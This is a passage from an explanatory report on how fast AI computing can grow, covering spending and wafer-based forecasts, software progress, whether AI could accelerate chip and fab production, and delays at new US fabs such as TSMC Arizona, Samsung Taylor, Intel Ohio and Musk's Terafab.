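The slowdown in this calculation comes from OpenAI's budget, not a shortage of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the amount of computing a dollar buys will keep growing at its historical rate. This looks optimistic while chips are scarce, since the rental price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. OpenAI's budget may also grow faster than the company expected in 2025.

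### When spending stops rising

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, also starts from money. He compared the largest training systems of three years.

| Year | Training system | Computing speed, 16-bit operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 7.2e18 |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | 1e20 |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1e21 |

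The speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Computing per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth comes from larger budgets. The 2024 system cost $4 billion to $5 billion and the Abilene site $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible and thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

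If budgets stop growing after 2028, computing would grow only through the 1.4-fold yearly improvement in computing per dollar. Growth of 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028 would raise computing about 2,000-fold. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22.5 years, until around 2050.

Nesov expects each increase in computing to help less after 2028 because developers will run short of text. He estimates that a 2028 model might ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest training sets disclosed by early 2025 held about 40 trillion. Developers can reuse text several times, but the model gradually learns less from each repetition.

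The 22.5-year figure assumes that spending levels off, so the argument depends on AI revenue. Reaching $140 billion already looks easier than it did in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, though that covers all of its computing rather than one training system.

### Counting money and counting wafers

A commenter on Nesov's post proposed counting wafers instead. The computing used in a training run equals computing per unit of chip area, times the area made worldwide, times the share of chips that the run uses, times the length of the run. Using the same rates as Dean, the commenter put current growth at 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.3-fold a year. Once AI companies use up the spare wafers and one developer's share can't rise further, growth falls to perhaps 1.3-fold a year for area and 1.2-fold for computing per area, or 1.56-fold combined.

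| Assumed growth a year | Source of the rate | Years for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | Largest training systems, 2022 to 2026 | 6 |
| 2.25-fold | Dean's forecast for the world's stock, to 2027 | 9 |
| 1.69-fold | Dean's rates for chip output after 2027 | 15 |
| 1.56-fold | The commenter | 17 |
| 1.4-fold | Nesov | 22.5 |

The commenter suggested that Nesov's rate was too low because chip designers would accept lower profit margins when demand slowed. Nesov replied that margins make up at most 60 percent of a training system's cost. Removing them would save only 2.8 of the 22.5 years, because they can be removed only once. He added that wafers are getting more complicated to make, so the cost per unit of area probably won't fall.

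The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about what limits growth. Suppose computing per dollar normally improves 1.4-fold a year, chip area grows 1.25-fold and computing per area grows 1.35-fold. If AI companies double their spending, the money method predicts 2.8-fold growth in the computing they buy, but the fabs can supply only 1.7-fold growth. Buyers then bid against one another, raising the price of computing by about 18 percent. Something like this happened in 2026, when rental prices rose and ASML's Fouquet described demand as "clearly outpacing supply", according to IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*.

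If spending stays flat, the money method gives 1.4-fold growth and the wafer method 1.7-fold. The wafer method is probably better for the first few years, because chipmakers would already have paid for the fabs under construction and would cut prices to keep them running. But they would also stop starting new fabs. Once the last fabs under construction reached full production, chip area would level off and computing would grow only as fast as computing per area, about 1.35-fold a year, which is close to Nesov's rate.

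A forecast for the early 2030s therefore needs both methods. Wafer production limits growth in AI computing as long as AI companies want more chips than the fabs can make. If investment fell, spending would become the limit, but only after several years, because fabs already under construction would continue to open.

### Whether better software could make up for fewer chips

Slower growth in chip supply might matter little if developers keep finding better algorithms. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, software provides more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have multiplied the effect of a given amount of training computing by about 3.5 each year, though their 95 percent range runs from roughly 2 to 37. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so by this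 estimate software has contributed nearly as much.

But software research also needs chips, so if experiments are the main limit on finding better algorithms, slower chip growth holds back both hardware and software. Whitfill and colleagues assume this limit in their main model, and the assumption rules out an explosion of AI progress from software alone. When they added human researchers as a second input and let staff numbers keep growing, halving the growth in computing still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in the main model.

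AI systems could change this by doing research work. In surveys, Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold, although METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold speed-up. All these figures concern coding, and faster coding helps less once researchers are waiting for chips to run experiments.

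Choosing better experiments, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste, would get more out of the same chips. With the median settings from December 2025 in the group's model, improvements in taste alone aren't enough for runaway progress after AI has taken over research, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 percent longer than the one before. But in 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster. The model leaves out AI-run chip manufacturing, which could ease the chip limit.

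Recent progress fits both views. Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, compared with seven over the longer run. OpenAI's research computing had grown at a roughly steady rate since 2018, so more chips alone don't explain the faster doubling. Better algorithms may explain it, but Kokotajlo leans towards a temporary cause: in 2024, developers began using a far larger share of their computing for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. They can't keep increasing that share once it makes up most of their training.

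Better evidence would come from a period when computing grew more slowly while developers kept hiring and using AI for research. Even then, the effect might be delayed. Another commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if developers stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. By that estimate, a slowdown in chip growth in 2029 might not visibly slow AI until 2031 or 2032.

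## Whether advanced AI could speed up chip manufacturing

The AI Futures Project's model includes AI speeding up AI research but leaves out the factories that make AI chips. If AI could do all the office and engineering work at TSMC, ASML and their suppliers, it might also shorten the time it takes to build fabs and lithography machines, and so increase its own supply of computing. For the first two or three years, the gain in wafers would probably be small, because most of the fabs and machines due in that time are already under construction or on order. Better chip designs for existing fabs could add computing sooner. Over ten years, the gain would depend largely on whether AI could also expand the workforces and suppliers that build fabs and lithography machines.

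### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

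| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and make new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and the percentages do not account for obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because that work is entirely digital and AI companies have data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices. Production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

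A loop accelerates if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles the result. Suppose AI does all the research, its research speed rises in step with its efficiency, and efficiency doubles *r* times whenever total research effort doubles. Then:

> time for the next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the last doubling

Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for *r* in software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before, while at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long. For hardware, each past doubling of research and development came with about five doublings of computing per dollar. Forethought expects a lower number for AI's work alone, because the past figure includes spending on experiments and equipment. The formula also leaves out the delays in the table, which matter most for fabs.

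The industry's history gives some reason to doubt that advanced AI could speed up chip manufacturing. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* points out that for decades chipmakers have used better chips to develop the next ones. The industry grew faster than the world economy, but its growth rate didn't keep rising. But people did most of the research in those decades, and their number couldn't double whenever chips improved. The history is therefore weaker evidence about a period in which AI does the research.

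### Better chips from existing fabs

A better design raises the computing capacity per chip without requiring another fab. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) calculates how much sooner a chip could be finished if AI sped up some stages of the project more than others. The shares and speed-ups below are hypothetical inputs from Wang's middle scenario, chosen to show how the stages combine.

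| Stage | Share of project time now | Assumed speed-up | Time left, as a share of the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying and describing the circuit | 15% | 4-fold | 4% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2-fold | 18% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25-fold | 16% |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.03-fold | 19% |
| Testing and qualifying the finished chip | 10% | 1.2-fold | 8% |
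| Extra work to document and approve changes | | | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 68% |

The project takes about a third less time, even though AI does some of the work four times as fast. If AI did the first three stages instantly and the other stages took as long as before, 33 percent of the original time would remain, so a project of two and a half years would take ten months.

Companies that sell chip-design software report much larger speed-ups for single tasks. One of them, Cadence, says one validation loop went from five weeks to under a day. Wang warns that such figures don't measure the time for a whole chip and can't be multiplied together.

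AI might save more time by catching mistakes before manufacturing. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14 percent of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, and 75 percent ran late. Each extra version requires at least one more pass through the fab, which takes 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a 2021 industry account that Wang also cites.

These gains come on top of the improvements chip designers already make. In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Dean assumed that AI's help with design would raise computing per unit of chip area in 2027 by only about 9 percent.

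### A fab engineer's estimate

SEMI forecasts that wafer capacity at 7 nanometres and below will grow 14 percent a year. An engineer who develops AI tools at a Samsung fab in the United States expects that growth to rise to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two to three years if AI can do all computer-based office work at ten times human speed. The engineer published this estimate in an informal online analysis, researched and written with heavy use of an AI model.

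The growth rate would thus be 20 to 30 percent higher, but the effect on output would be smaller at first. After three years, the world would have 8 to 11 percent more advanced capacity than under SEMI's forecast.

The engineer calls the 20 to 30 percent a guess based on personal experience and reading about how fabs expand, not the result of a fab model. The analysis also gives ASML's EUV output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is right. At 65 a quarter, ASML would make 260 machines a year, and the machine shortage that the engineer counts as a main obstacle would hardly exist.

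The engineer has spent over three years applying AI to fab work, so their description of that work is more useful than the growth rate. Improving the yield of a new process takes repeated trials with real wafers. The process has hundreds or thousands of steps, and a change in step 50 may cause defects in step 350. Some faults appear only when a fab runs about 1,000 wafers a day. AI can analyse defects quickly, but only after the fab has produced wafers that have them.

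Suppose a fab needs five rounds of trials, each with 16 weeks of processing and four weeks of analysis. The rounds take 100 weeks in total. If AI cut the analysis time to almost nothing, they would still take about 80 weeks. If AI also chose better trials, so that the fab needed only three rounds, they would take about 48 weeks. Most of the gain in this example comes from needing fewer rounds, which is also harder to predict than faster analysis. Real fabs start new batches before earlier ones finish, so their rounds overlap.

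Other steps also have waiting times. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and tests that reveal early equipment failures run for weeks or months. The engineer estimates that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including setup in the fab.

Existing uses of AI and faster computing fit this account. Wang reports that Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys, another design-software company, made some of the calculations for lithography masks 40 to 60 times faster. An industry analysis linked AI in selected fab operations to only 3 to 5 percent more equipment throughput. Today's tools do far less than the AI in the engineer's scenario, so the gains from that AI could be larger.

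### Skilled labour as the limit

Other researchers see a shortage of skilled workers as the main obstacle. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper, that this shortage makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone will provide more than 1e36 FLOP of cumulative computing by 2034. They say this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely, but they still consider a significant expansion of chip manufacturing plausible.

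The limit of 1e36 operations is very high. An H100 running at its top 8-bit speed all year performs about 6.3e22 operations. Suppose the output of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year from about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Running nonstop, all the chips in use could then perform a total of about 6e33 operations by the end of 2034, less than 1 percent of the limit. Output would have to grow about fivefold every year to reach the limit by then.

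The result is therefore evidence against an explosive expansion of chip production, but it gives no reason to expect that a shortage of workers will prevent growth from continuing at today's rate. It also assumes that people do the skilled work. If AI could do that work, Negele and colleagues' limit would rise, but the physical delays the engineer describes would still restrict how far.

The two analyses also differ on how hard it is to find workers. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, write that fabs can't operate at scale without a steady supply of people with specialized skills and cleanroom experience. A Washington Examiner headline, *157,000 workers short*, gives a figure for the gap in the United States. The Samsung engineer thinks training can close it. Entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks, and a full technician's qualification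 takes about two years. AI could improve and expand the courses.

That answer works for technicians but less well for experts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the know-how needed to fine-tune a fab and reach a profitable yield as highly specialized and hard to replicate. The people who make EUV optics at Zeiss also need years of training. AI could in principle replace much of the experts' judgement, but it would first have to learn things that they have never written down or that their employers keep secret. TSMC and ASML could train AI on their own records, but an AI company without such a partner would have a much harder time.

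Labour's share of a fab's costs doesn't settle the dispute. In a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, output depends on labour *L* and capital *K* as follows:

> output = *L*^α × *K*^(1−α)

Here α is also labour's share of costs. If α is 0.25, ten times as much effective labour raises output 1.8-fold with the same buildings and machines. But this function applies only where extra labour can partly replace machines. A fab whose EUV machines already run all day can't print more wafers by adding engineers, so the gain there could be close to zero. If labour is the input in shortest supply, as it may be at an optics maker, output could rise more than 1.8-fold.

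### Which steps AI could shorten

The table sorts the main steps by the limit that seems most important for each, though most steps face more than one. The sorting is a judgement based partly on the Samsung engineer's account.

| Step | Main limit | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing chips and fabs | Skilled office work | Most of the work | Physical tests, approval of the design |
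| Permits | Government decisions | Prepare applications | Reviews and objections |
| Construction | Manual labour | Coordinate crews and deliveries | Building work, hardening of concrete |
| EUV optics | Rare manual skills | Train workers, find faults | Making and measuring the mirrors |
| Assembling and installing machines | Skilled manual labour and testing | Plan work, diagnose problems | Assembly, shipping, trial runs |
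| Ramp-up | Processing time of trial wafers | Analyse defects, choose better trials | 14 to 20 weeks for each full trial |
| Running the fab | Speed of the machines | Improve schedules and maintenance | Repairs by hand |

Processing times and construction times delay output, but they don't fix its volume. A wafer that spends 16 weeks in a fab doesn't stop the fab from finishing thousands of others every week. Likewise, a fab that takes three years to build doesn't stop companies from building twice as many at once. Suppose each round of construction multiplies capacity by *k* and takes *T* years. The yearly growth factor is then:

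> *k*^(1/*T*)

If each four-year round of construction doubles capacity, capacity grows 19 percent a year. Shortening the round to three years raises growth to 26 percent. Building more in each round can add as much as building faster, since tripling capacity every four years raises growth to 32 percent.

This weakens the engineer's case beyond the first three years. AI couldn't do much in that time because concrete work and trial wafers take so long. But growth would stay below 20 percent for a decade only if machines, trained builders or money also stayed scarce. AI could increase the supply of machines and builders if it helped suppliers train people and add production lines. Funding would depend on whether investors expected the new fabs to be profitable.

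### AI-directed workers and robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published by Forethought, expect much larger gains in physical work. In their first stage, which doesn't need advanced robots, manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they do and advise them in real time. They estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and that better organization would triple output on top of that. Office workers moving to manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones would double it again. Together these gains multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

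The estimate compares average workers and firms with the best ones in the whole economy. TSMC and ASML are already among the best-run manufacturers, so the threefold gain from organization probably overstates what AI could do for them. That gain may be more realistic for construction firms and small parts suppliers. The workers who switch jobs would also need training before they could assemble an EUV machine.

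In the second stage, robots would build more robots and the factories to make them. The world's robot population most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that a doubling might take about a year if AI did all the thinking and physical technology stayed as it is today. They also expect robot production to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. But they expect all of this to start later and move more slowly than progress in AI itself, partly because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI system.

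The Samsung engineer doubts that humanoid robots would help fabs much. Specialized machines already do nearly all the work inside an advanced fab except maintenance and repair. Fewer mistakes by technicians might raise output by less than 1 percent. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before relying on them.

That objection concerns robots that run a fab, but Davidson and Hadshar's argument depends mainly on robots that build factories and machines. If robots could make and assemble the parts of an EUV machine, ASML could expand without waiting for people to learn the work. Nobody has shown that robots can do this, and the engineer thinks ordinary human research is unlikely to produce humanoid robots within ten years.

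### A comparison with ASML's expansion

The engineer would take the idea of faster manufacturing more seriously if AI helped ASML go from making about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. With strong demand and ordinary management, ASML plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is studying another 30 percent increase for 2028, which would still leave it well short of 200 machines a year.

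If ASML carries out both increases, chipmakers will have about 535 EUV machines by the end of 2028, compared with 470 if it kept shipping 65 a year. The expansion would thus add 14 percent to the number of machines in three years, while the engineer expects AI to add 8 to 11 percent to wafer capacity. The comparison is loose, because newer chips need more exposure passes per wafer and ASML hasn't committed to the second increase. Still, the engineer's guess looks cautious, since it is no larger than the effect of one supplier's normal expansion.

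SEMI's 14 percent is also out of date as a baseline, because TSMC and ASML have since raised their plans. Any gain from AI would add to a faster expansion that doesn't need advanced AI. But companies are already shortening assembly times and getting more wafers out of existing fabs, which may leave fewer easy improvements for AI to find.

### How far chip production could grow

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures chip production by the energy that AI chips use. It puts their share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 percent and assumes this could rise 100-fold, to 10 to 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy used by AI chips by 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 100,000. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would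 multiply it by a further billion.

Chip technology is limited by how much computing a chip can do per unit of energy. Today's chips perform about 1e13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information, allows about 3e19 operations per joule if each operation erases ten bits, which is 3 million times today's efficiency. The current kind of chip seems able to improve only about 200-fold, and further gains would need a new technology.

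These limits are too distant to help predict how fast production will grow. For the nearer term, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated that transformative AI might need between 70,000 and 200 million wafers a year in the late 2030s. Four chip designers already used about 400,000 logic wafers in 2025. The upper estimate is 17 times SEMI's figure for world capacity at 7 nanometres and below that year.

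| Yearly growth in capacity | Increase after 3 years | Years to grow 17-fold | Years to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (SEMI's forecast) | 1.5-fold | 22 | 88 |
| 18.2% (top of the engineer's range) | 1.7-fold | 17 | 69 |
| 30% | 2.2-fold | 11 | 44 |
| 100% (if fabs doubled as fast as Davidson and Hadshar's robots) | 8-fold | 4 | 17 |

The engineer's AI would bring the 17-fold increase forward by about five years, from 2047 to 2042, which is still after the late 2030s. With growth of 30 percent a year, the increase would come around 2036. The last row also assumes that the doubling starts immediately, but fabs begun on the day such AI appeared would take years to reach high output. For a while, AI chip output could grow faster than total capacity if manufacturers shifted wafers from other products.

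## New fabs in the United States: announced and actual opening dates

Since 2022 the United States has paid chipmakers to build fabs in the country, but those fabs have been slow to start production. Of the four large projects compared here, only TSMC's first Arizona fab was making chips in volume by December 2026, and TSMC had announced it two years before Congress passed the subsidy. The longest delays were at Samsung and Intel, which didn't have enough customers for their new fabs.

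### What the CHIPS Act offered

The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, including about $39 billion to support factories. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) had reported the same amounts from the draft act. The act also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company spends on a fab and its machines, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. To qualify, a company must start construction by the end of 2026.

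The government negotiated each grant separately and paid it in stages. Recipients had to agree not to substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, and they couldn't spend the money on share buybacks. By early 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of its $7.8 billion award, according to ABC News' *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio*. Samsung's maximum award fell from $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion when the company scaled back its plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*.

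A groundbreaking in late 2026 is weak evidence of when a fab will open, because the tax deadline gives companies a reason to start building early. TSMC started work on the fifth phase of its Arizona site on 4 December 2026 (AppleInsider, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*, 2026). *Дешёвые iPhone откладываются* relays a Korean newspaper's report that SK Hynix would begin a memory plant in Ohio before the credit expired, but SK Hynix said on 1 December that it hadn't made a final decision (EconoTimes, *SK hynix Keeps Proposed Ohio DRAM Plant Decision Open as 2026 Ends*, 2026).

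### From an award to finished wafers

A company first needs permits, most of them from state and local governments. The federal Environmental Protection Agency issues less than 5 percent of US environmental permits, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. Air-quality permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects, according to a White House report cited by VerWey. He also warned that federal grants could trigger a full environmental review, which took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018. The four fabs avoided that wait because their owners had started building before the government announced the awards in 2024.

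Permits can also slow a fab that is already running, because changing its machines may require a new permit. Intel's fab in Aloha, Oregon, got a flexible air permit that allowed 150 to 200 changes as long as total emissions stayed under a limit. VerWey reports that this saved Intel hundreds of business days.

After construction, the company installs machines, runs trial wafers and then qualifies the fab by showing that it can reliably make a customer's chips. Samsung planned to finish checking its processes at Taylor, Texas, by the end of 2026 and to take full-scale orders in 2027, according to CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026).

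| Fab | First machines installed | Planned production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 7 to 11 months |
| Samsung Taylor | April 2026 | 2027 | 9 to 20 months |
| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | October 2026 | End of 2028 | About 26 months |

TSMC's finished cleanroom will have gone most of a year without machines. Intel also finished the Fab 62 building well before it began installing machines, and it hasn't said which process the fab will run. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the date for TSMC's machines, and *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* (Tom's Hardware) gives Intel's dates.

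### Four fabs and their dates

| Fab | Announced | Construction began | First promised production | Latest date | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | April 2021 | 2024 | In volume production since late 2024 | 4 nm |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | By December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 3 nm |
| Samsung Taylor | November 2021 | 2022 | Second half of 2024 | 2027 | 2 nm (4 nm in the first plan) |
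| Intel Ohio, first fab | January 2022 | September 2022 | 2025 | 2030 to 2031 | Not specified |

In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first fab to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment. It made up most of the lost time and began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, just within its original schedule. Chen reports that the fab was profitable by July 2026.

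TSMC originally planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026, according to Tweakers' *TSMC's 3nm-chipfabriek in Arizona begint productie in 2026*. In January 2024 it delayed production to 2027 or 2028 and said the details depended partly on US government support. It later settled on 2028, then moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. TSMC could shorten the schedule by several months to meet demand because it had already put up the building.

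The opening date of Samsung's Taylor fab slipped several times (Tech Times, *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027*, 2026). Work stalled in 2024 and early 2025, and reports cited by Tom's Hardware blamed a lack of committed customers and poor yields from the planned process. Samsung's contract chipmaking lines were running at about half of capacity in late 2024. Switching Taylor from 4-nanometre to 2-nanometre chips caused part of the last delay, and TrendForce attributed an earlier one to subsidies that hadn't arrived.

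Tesla revived the project in July 2025 by signing a $16.5 billion contract for chips through 2033, and Samsung began installing machines nine months later. In November 2026 Samsung was preparing to begin trial operations in December, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). CNews had expected them to start by early October.

Mass production could still start late in 2027 or afterwards. A delay of about six months to Tesla's AI6 chip has pushed its volume production towards the end of 2027. TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML* reports that volume production of another Tesla chip, AI5, may also be delayed beyond 2027, mostly because a design partner gave its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable orders. If so, the Taylor fab could be ready before the chips it was meant to make.

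Intel slowed its Ohio project deliberately. Tom's Hardware's *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade* quotes an Intel executive who promised to continue "at a slower pace" but to speed up if customers wanted more chips. The company was losing money and had few outside customers. Lip-Bu Tan, its chief executive since 2025, said it had invested too much too soon. By the end of 2025, Intel had spent more than $5 billion of a planned $28 billion on the site (WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026)). In October 2026, it installed the first major roof truss and kept the same dates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel’s $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*.

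Intel and Samsung slowed construction during a boom in AI chips. Customers wanted advanced chips mostly from TSMC, whose yields were better. Industry estimates from April 2026 put the yield of 2-nanometre chips at 50 to 60 percent for Samsung and 80 to 90 percent for TSMC, according to Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production*. A new fab may therefore lack enough customers even during a worldwide shortage.

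Demand for Intel's manufacturing is improving. On 18 November 2026 Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A-P, one of Intel's newest processes, but did not name the customer (UA.News' *Intel signs first external chip manufacturing contract*). If that contract had come in 2023, Intel would have had a reason to keep building in Ohio at full speed.

### Build times in other countries

VerWey, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. He counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production.

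| Place | Average days, 1990–2020 | Average days, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | |
| South Korea | 620 | |
| Taiwan | 654 | 642 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | |
| China | 701 | 675 |
| Americas | 736 | 918 (United States only) |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | |

In the 1990s a US fab took an average of 665 days to build, about the same as in Taiwan. By the 2010s it took 918 days, nine months longer than in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 1,300 days to reach volume production, twice Taiwan's average for the 2010s. The Tom's Hardware article *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the same ratio for construction time in its headline.

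These comparisons exaggerate the effect of location. The data set mixes advanced fabs with small, simple ones and leaves out extensions to existing fabs, which is how TSMC often expands. Production can also begin well before a fab reaches high volume. Among fabs that can process at least 100,000 wafers a month, Taiwan's average was 731 days, but that covers only four fabs, and the United States built none of that size.

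TSMC's first fab in Japan is a closer comparison. It took about 32 months from groundbreaking in April 2022 to mass production at the end of 2024, compared with about 43 months for the first Arizona fab. But the Japanese fab makes older and simpler chips, so the difference isn't all due to location.

VerWey blames permits for part of the US slowdown, but he counts from the start of construction, so his data can't show much about the permits a company needs before it builds. The dates of the four fabs suggest that those permits had a limited effect, since each company broke ground within about a year of its announcement. Intel may also have waited on purpose. Engadget's *Intel once again delays its long-awaited Ohio chip fabrication facilities* cites a *Washington Post* report that Intel held back the groundbreaking, seemingly to press Congress to pass the CHIPS Act.

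Slow US construction could plausibly add nine months to a year to a project. Intel's opening date has slipped by five to six years and Samsung's by about three, so slow construction doesn't explain most of each delay. The best-supported explanation is a lack of customers, made worse by poor yields at Samsung and financial trouble at Intel.

Weak demand has delayed fabs outside the United States too. Samsung halted its P5 fab in South Korea and revived it when AI companies needed more memory. TSMC had planned older processes for its second Japanese fab, then switched to 3-nanometre chips, as Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026) reports.

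### Terafab as a test

Elon Musk's planned Terafab factory in Texas will test whether a newcomer can build faster than TSMC. Musk is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2028, but with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026).

The Grimes County site was at the foundation stage in September 2026. The table shows when volume production would start if the companies matched other schedules from that month.

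| Schedule | Time from start of construction | Result for Terafab |
|---|---|---|
| VerWey's world average | 682 days to first production | August 2028 |
| VerWey's US average, 2010–2020 | 918 days to first production | March 2029 |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | 42 to 44 months to volume production | Spring 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis forecast | 43 months: 20 to build, 17 to equip, 6 to ramp up | Mid-2030 |
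| Musk's target | 22 to 27 months | Third or fourth quarter of 2028 |

Musk's companies would have to reach high-volume production in about the time the average fab has taken to start production. The forecast by SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, looks more realistic because it matches what TSMC achieved with decades of experience.

The first check on Musk's schedule will be a test chip, due by about June 2027 from a small research fab in Austin. SemiAnalysis expects constructing the building to take 15 months from April 2026 and installing the machines another six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026). The fab would then process its first wafers around the start of 2028.

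Intel joined the Terafab project in April 2026 to supply the manufacturing process. IO+'s *Elon Musk's Terafab puts the chip sector under pressure* (2026) named 18A, but later reports name the newer 14A. Intel plans to start high-volume production with 14A in the second half of 2028, so Terafab would be copying a process that Intel had barely used at scale. Tesla may buy chips from Intel's fabs if Terafab is late, according to World Journal's *馬斯克晶圓雄心 傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*.

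The same article reports that Terafab told ASML it might need up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030. One hundred machines would be about a quarter of ASML's output over those years if ASML ships 85 in 2027 and 110 in each later year. ASML's internal forecasts reportedly included little of this demand because people at ASML thought Musk's goals were too ambitious. Dassen had said in July that ASML's guidance included Terafab's plans, so ASML may be counting on a much smaller order.

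In May, ASML's Fouquet said Musk was very serious about the project but warned that it would strain suppliers already short of capacity. Musk says ASML has since sped up its deliveries. But World Journal reports that at least one EUV machine due at the end of 2026 may be delayed to early 2027, and Tom's Hardware reports that the first delivery will be in mid-2027. Neither date would hold up the research fab, because it won't be ready for the machine by then.

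| Part of the plan | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research fab in Austin | Under construction |
| First phase in Grimes County, $16.8 billion | Early construction |
| Use of Intel's 14A process | Intel has joined; no production yet |
| Up to 100 EUV machines | Reported talks only |
| 1 million wafers a month around 2032 | Target given informally to suppliers |
| Chips for 1,000 gigawatts a year | Stated goal only |

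The last two goals are inconsistent. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that the million wafers a month would include 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for logic. At Patel's rates for Nvidia's Rubin chips, that is enough memory for about 49 gigawatts a year and enough logic for about 65. A thousand gigawatts a year would take roughly 20 times as much memory. Even the million wafers a month would need about 190 EUV machines at the speed Patel assumes, nearly twice as many as Terafab has discussed with ASML. The project also hasn't named a partner for the memory process.

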